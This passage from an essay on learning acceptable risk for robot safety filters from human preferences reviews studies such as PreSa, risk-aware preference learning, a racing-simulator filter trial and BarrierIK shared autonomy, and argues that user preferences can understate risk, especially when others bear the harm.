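- The person perceives how much riskier one setting is than the other.
- The choice reflects that risk and not just comfort or speed.
- The model that turns choices into scores fits the way people weigh rare and severe harm.
- The person who chooses is also the one who bears the harm.

### Can people see the risk?

The user in the quadruped experiment judged 120 runs. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%, so the user would most likely have seen none. Even 120 runs without an accident show only that the accident rate is below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence, which is 25 times the rate in this example. The evidence about any single setting is much weaker, because the search spreads the runs over many settings. At the same confidence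 level, three runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 63%.

Most users would see no accident and underestimate the risk. The few who see one would greatly overestimate it, because one accident in 120 runs is a rate of 0.8%, about eight times the true rate.

Near misses can help an observer judge the risk of a collision. Suppose the wall robot's smallest clearance in each run is normally distributed around an average of 30 cm. The robot hits the wall in 0.13% of runs if the standard deviation is 10 cm, and in 2.3% if it is 15 cm. An observer might notice that a robot with the larger deviation stops less consistently, but would need roughly 50 runs of each to tell the two apart reliably. Near misses also give no warning of some failures, such as a camera that occasionally misses an obstacle altogether.

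Psychologists have studied how people learn about rare events from experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the usual experiment. Participants see two buttons on a computer screen, and each click pays out a random amount. Nobody tells them the odds. In one version, they can try both buttons before making a single choice that counts, and in others every click counts. The researchers then compare their choices with those of people who read the possible amounts and their probabilities.

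*Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* explains that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. It suggests that people learning from experience may not meet the rare event often enough, or may give more weight to recent events, which are usually the common ones. If an option has a 5% chance of a loss, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the loss. According to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people in experiments where they learn from experience consistently underweight events with a chance below 20%. Most accidents that a safety filter should prevent are far rarer than that.

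The timing of an accident may also affect which setting people prefer. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarises studies in which people's sensitivity to a rare event fell just after it happened, was lowest about three trials later and was highest after 12 to 15 trials. If robot users behave the same way, their ranking of two settings could depend on when they last saw a crash.

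A designer could instead tell users the estimated accident rate, but users might then give it too much weight. The same person could choose one setting after reading the rate and a riskier one after watching the robot. These experiments mostly used gambles for money, so the size of the effect for robots is uncertain.

### Risk, comfort or speed?

A larger α makes the wall robot arrive sooner, brake harder and have less room for error. A person may like or dislike the setting for any of these reasons. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) accordingly treats people's preferences as an unknown mixture of several objectives. Some changes, such as swapping the values of the wall robot's margins a and φ, affect the protection without changing what the person sees.

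Researchers can separate the objectives by asking people about each one. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) ask people which of two recorded runs does the task better and whether each run is safe. Their method, PreSa, trains a controller to match the preferences while requiring it to agree with the safety labels to a set degree. Unlike Cosner and colleagues, they don't assume that every unsafe run ranks below every safe one, because people may prefer some unsafe runs for how well they do the task.

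PreSa was tested with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. It was compared with a controller trained on a single "general preference" covering both the task and safety. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced which run, judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe and 77% of the other controller's. If each figure comes from 60 runs, as the description suggests, the difference is only five runs and could easily be chance.

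Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training, learns separate reward and cost functions and then trains a controller. A version of it produced safe runs only 63% of the time, so separate feedback about safety is not enough if the training method uses it badly.

Safety labels don't show how much risk people accept either, because the designer chooses how closely the controller must match the labels. In one simulated drone task, Gong and colleagues raised the required agreement from 0.55 to 0.95, and unsafe behaviour fell from 2.21 to 0.72 times the permitted level. The labels were the same each time, but only the strictest of the five values they tried kept unsafe behaviour within the limit.

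A person's choice also depends on the options available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about those options. Suppose an operator always stops the wall robot 1 m from the wall because the joystick is too coarse for closer work. If the robot assumes the operator could easily have stopped at 20 cm, it will conclude that the operator is very cautious. Such a mistake is easy to detect when a person does something the robot assumed was impossible, but this operator never does.

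A pairwise comparison gives people clear options, but the winner is only the best of those offered. For example, the quadruped's final α was the largest in the grid, so a larger value might have won.

### Average harm and the worst cases

Even if people perceive the risk and choose a setting based on it alone, the designer needs a model of how they weigh it. In the simplest model, people compare settings by their average cost per run. The table shows three settings with the same average cost.

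| Cost of a run | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 in one run out of 10, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in one run out of 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The last three columns show the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share s of runs. If F⁻¹(τ) is the cost that a share τ of runs does not exceed, then

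CVaR_s = (1/s) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with τ running from 1 − s to 1.

For the setting with the rare accident, the worst 5% of runs consists of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so those runs cost 20 on average. Someone who cares only about average cost over all runs has no preference among the three settings, but someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters prefers the one that always costs 1.

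Comparisons of single runs can favour the most dangerous setting. For example, one setting may always cause a loss of 1, while another causes an accident with a loss of 100 in one run out of 100 and no loss otherwise. A person who always picks the run with the smaller loss will choose the rare-accident setting in 99 comparisons out of 100. The Bradley–Terry model then scores that setting 4.6c higher, where c is the noise in the answers. The difference would be the same if the accident caused a loss of 1,000, because the person reports only which run was better, not by how much.

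### Why the Bradley–Terry model underestimates risk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) show that a similar problem arises when the model scores individual runs. They learn a cost for each run from comparisons and safety labels, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe, and train a controller whose average learned cost must not exceed zero. True safety costs are often asymmetric and heavy-tailed, with a few runs having far higher costs than the rest. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon afterwards. The standard model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution and so underestimates the average cost.

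Suppose a controller is run ten times and each run's cost is measured relative to the permitted limit. Nine runs have a true cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 20, so the average is 1.1 and the controller exceeds the limit. A model that gives the tenth run a cost of 3 ranks the runs correctly and gets every safety label right, but its average is −0.6, which is within the limit. Further training would do little to raise the 3, because the model already gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 95%.

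The remedy is a dead zone of width w > 0 above the limit. For a run with learned cost C, the probability of the label "unsafe" changes from 1/(1 + e^(−C)) to

1 / (1 + e^(−(C − w))).

With the dead zone, the model must assign an unsafe run a higher cost to fit its label equally well. Li and colleagues prove that training with the dead zone gives unsafe runs higher costs than training without it. They also add a term that favors more widely spread costs, which gives the controller a clearer signal to learn from.

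In tests on six simulated robot tasks, the controller exceeded the permitted cost in five with the standard Bradley–Terry model and in none with the dead zone. The table shows the average cost in the three navigation tasks, including that of a controller trained on the true costs.

| Task | Permitted | Bradley–Terry | With the dead zone | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
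| Pushing an object | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The dead zone also brought the learned distribution of costs much closer to the true one in these three tasks. The added safety reduced performance somewhat. In the pushing task, for example, the score was 3.20, compared with 4.09 for the standard model. Li and colleagues also gave the standard model a stricter limit, which lowered its costs but led to a worse balance between safety and performance. A designer who has only labels also would not know how much stricter to make the limit.

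The theorem shows that the learned costs of unsafe runs rise, but not that they reach the true values. If the model is trained only on the safety labels, the dead zone raises a run's learned cost by less than w. In the ten-run example, w would have to exceed 6 for the model's predicted average cost to break the limit. Li and colleagues found that w = 1 worked well and w = 2 made the controllers too cautious, so the right width depends on the true costs.

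While the controller trains, their algorithm adjusts w until the share of runs the model predicts to be unsafe matches the share in the labels. This would not help in the example, because the model already predicts the correct share, one run in ten, and is wrong only about how bad the unsafe runs are.

The method also assumes that the feedback contains no mistakes. The designers of the test tasks set the permitted costs, so the experiments show how well the method recovers a known limit, not how much risk people would accept.

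### Learning with a different attitude to risk

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, earlier showed how to learn from comparisons while optimising CVaR instead of the average. Their algorithm tries pairs of controllers, collects judgements of which run was better, and uses them to narrow down which controllers could be best. They prove that its average shortfall per trial, relative to the best controller, shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows.

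They apply CVaR in two ways. Static CVaR applies to the total cost of a run, while nested CVaR applies at every step and is more cautious. Suppose each of a run's two steps has an independent 10% chance of costing 10. The static CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, is 11. The nested CVaR is 20 because it counts the bad outcome at both steps, which happens in only 1% of runs.

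In both versions the designer chooses the share s. Zhao and colleagues used 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in their simulations. People's answers determine how good each run was, but not how much weight the worst runs should get. A small s also requires a lot of data, since the worst 1% of 120 runs is about one run.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead models the person with cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight rare bad events and feel losses more strongly than gains. In preliminary experiments on robots that move among people, this model recovered users' goals with substantially less error than an expected-utility model when the users were risk-sensitive in this way.

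But people who learn about a risk by watching a robot may underweight it. Suppose a person is indifferent between two settings, and the riskier one brings a benefit of 1 but adds a 1% chance of a collision. If they act as though the chance were 0.5%, they consider a collision 200 times as bad as the benefit is good. An expected-utility model, which uses the true 1%, would give a factor of 100. A model in which people treat the 1% chance as 4% would give only 25. Correcting for overweighting here would therefore make the robot take more risk than making no correction. The designer has to know how people learned about the risk before choosing a model.

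### What racing drivers liked

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, studied how people experience a filter while driving with it. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to race a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit in the game Assetto Corsa. The filter needs no equations of motion. A neural network learned to estimate Q(x, u), the smallest margin to the track edge or the nearest opponent if the driver gives command u now and the car then does everything possible to stay safe. The best value of Q over all commands is V(x). The filter looks for the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

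Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

This is the same kind of condition used in the camera-based filter that kept the robot arm from spilling sweets. Training the network took more than three weeks and included deliberately dangerous situations, such as braking too late for a corner. Nobody verified the learned Q, so the filter has no safety proof.

The researchers compared this smooth filter with a conventional one that uses the same Q but does nothing until V reaches zero, then takes over completely. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the conventional filter and 25 without one. Each drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with the assigned filter (or none), then five more without help. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so the groups had the same expectations.

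| Measure in the middle session | Smooth filter compared with none | Smooth filter compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Collisions with the opponent | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Perceived smoothness | No significant difference | Better |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

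The smooth filter had almost no failures. It intervened more often than the conventional filter, during 30% of the driving time compared with 20%, but changed the driver's command by 40% less on average. Measurements of the car's motion also showed a smoother ride. Participants rated their trust in the assistant, and those who had driven without one rated an imaginary assistant. They trusted the smooth filter significantly more than the imaginary assistant, but this was not true of the conventional filter.

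With groups of this size, the lack of a significant difference in failures doesn't prove that the two filters are equally safe. But both filters used the same estimate of danger, and they differed most clearly in smoothness and control. These differences are more likely than risk to explain why drivers preferred the smooth filter.

The choice of γ raises the same issue. Oh and colleagues chose γ = 0.7 after a trial among themselves because it felt smooth and gave a strong sense of control. A later test with a computer driver supported this value, based on a score that combined how much the filter changed the commands with how smooth the ride was. Neither test measured how much crash risk people would accept, and γ would not affect safety if Q were exact.

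Drivers may also adapt to the filter. In the last session, without help, the average lap time rose in both groups that had driven with a filter and fell in the group that had not. The differences were not significant, but Oh and colleagues suspect that drivers had started relying on the filters. A preference formed with a filter on may therefore be a poor guide to the risk a person would accept without it.

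### A popular controller that ignored obstacles

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) studied people who control a robot arm remotely in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. In shared autonomy, software blends the operator's command with its own suggestion. The blend can be unsafe even if the command and the suggestion are both safe. If the operator steers left around a post and the software suggests going right, the average leads straight into the post. BarrierIK therefore applies a barrier condition after the blending, when it calculates the arm's joint angles.

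The researchers compared BarrierIK with a controller that ignores obstacles and one that adds a penalty for getting close to them. They first ran all three without an operator, in a narrow shelf and among moving obstacles. BarrierIK spent less time in contact with obstacles than the penalty method did, and its minimum clearance was better, though still negative. The arm sometimes touched an obstacle because the software moves it in steps and satisfies the condition only approximately. BarrierIK did not always have fewer collisions. Among the moving obstacles, it averaged 2.05 per run, compared with 1.55 for the penalty method, with large variation between runs.

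Ten people then used virtual reality to pick up three cubes and place them in a basket, trying each controller with and without shared autonomy. Most preferred either BarrierIK with shared autonomy or the obstacle-ignoring controller without it. These two options also received the best ratings overall, including for how safe they felt. With so few participants, none of the differences in ratings between pairs of options was statistically significant.

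Guler and colleagues say in their summary that participants reported greater trust in shared autonomy with BarrierIK, but the questionnaire they describe covers workload, control, assistance and perceived safety, not trust. The contact time and clearance measurements come from the runs without an operator, so they don't show whether people preferred the controllers that kept the arm further from obstacles.

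### Is liking a filter evidence that its risk is right?

A preferred setting can be a poor measure of how much risk a person accepts. In the teleoperation study, some people's favourite controller provided no protection from obstacles. They may have liked its predictability. They also risked little, since the arm was virtual and a trial failed only after more than five collisions. In the racing game, a crash delayed the driver by a few seconds while the car restarted from a standstill. These choices are weak evidence of the risk people would accept in a real car or beside a real arm.

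Whether people like a filter also affects safety, because they may switch off one they dislike. Oh and colleagues mention that some drivers disable lane-keeping systems because the car bounces between the lane markings, even though the systems reduce lane departures. Suppose a filter prevents 80% of accidents when it is on, but people use it on only half of their trips. If all trips are equally risky, it prevents 40% of accidents overall, while a filter that prevents 60% and runs on 90% of trips prevents 54%. Satisfaction can therefore help predict whether people will use a filter, but the designer still has to measure how many accidents it prevents.

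To measure how much risk people accept, an experimenter would have to vary risk separately from speed and comfort. Participants could choose between two settings that move the robot in nearly the same way but have different accident rates. The experimenter could tell one group the rates and show another group enough simulated runs to include accidents. If the groups chose very differently, neither group's choices could serve as the measure of risk tolerance.

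### When others bear the harm

A well-informed choice is still a poor guide to acceptable risk if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a riskier setting saves a passenger a minute per trip, which is worth 50 cents to them. It also adds a one-in-a-million chance per trip of an accident that does $5 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 per trip. If the passenger bears 5% of that harm and a pedestrian bears the rest, the passenger's own expected loss is 25 cents. The passenger would choose the riskier setting, although the total expected harm is ten times the benefit.

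The drivers who prefer a rolling stop are in a similar position. Surveying more drivers would estimate their preferences more precisely but would still leave out pedestrians. Surveying only pedestrians would bias the estimate the other way, because they bear the harm but not the delay.

This is the main case for a fixed limit that users cannot loosen. Oh and colleagues describe the conditions under which a machine must operate safely as a "social contract" between its operator, the public and policymakers. A regulator could set the required clearance and the highest acceptable accident rate, and users could choose the nominal controller and any filter settings that meet both. Users could also ask for more caution, as long as that doesn't endanger anyone else. For example, a car that brakes much earlier than other drivers expect may cause a collision behind it.

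A regulator also has access to more evidence than a single user. If a fleet makes 100,000 trips with a setting whose accident rate is 1 in 1,000 trips, its records will contain about 100 accidents, while most people who watch 120 trips will see none.

However, a fixed limit also depends on somebody's judgement of how much risk is acceptable, and that judgement can be wrong. A limit that is too strict delays everyone and may lead people to choose machines without a filter. The case for a fixed limit is also weaker when the user bears nearly all the harm, as a racing driver does when practising alone on a closed track. Such a driver has a good claim to choose their own level of risk, but needs to know the accident rate to do so.
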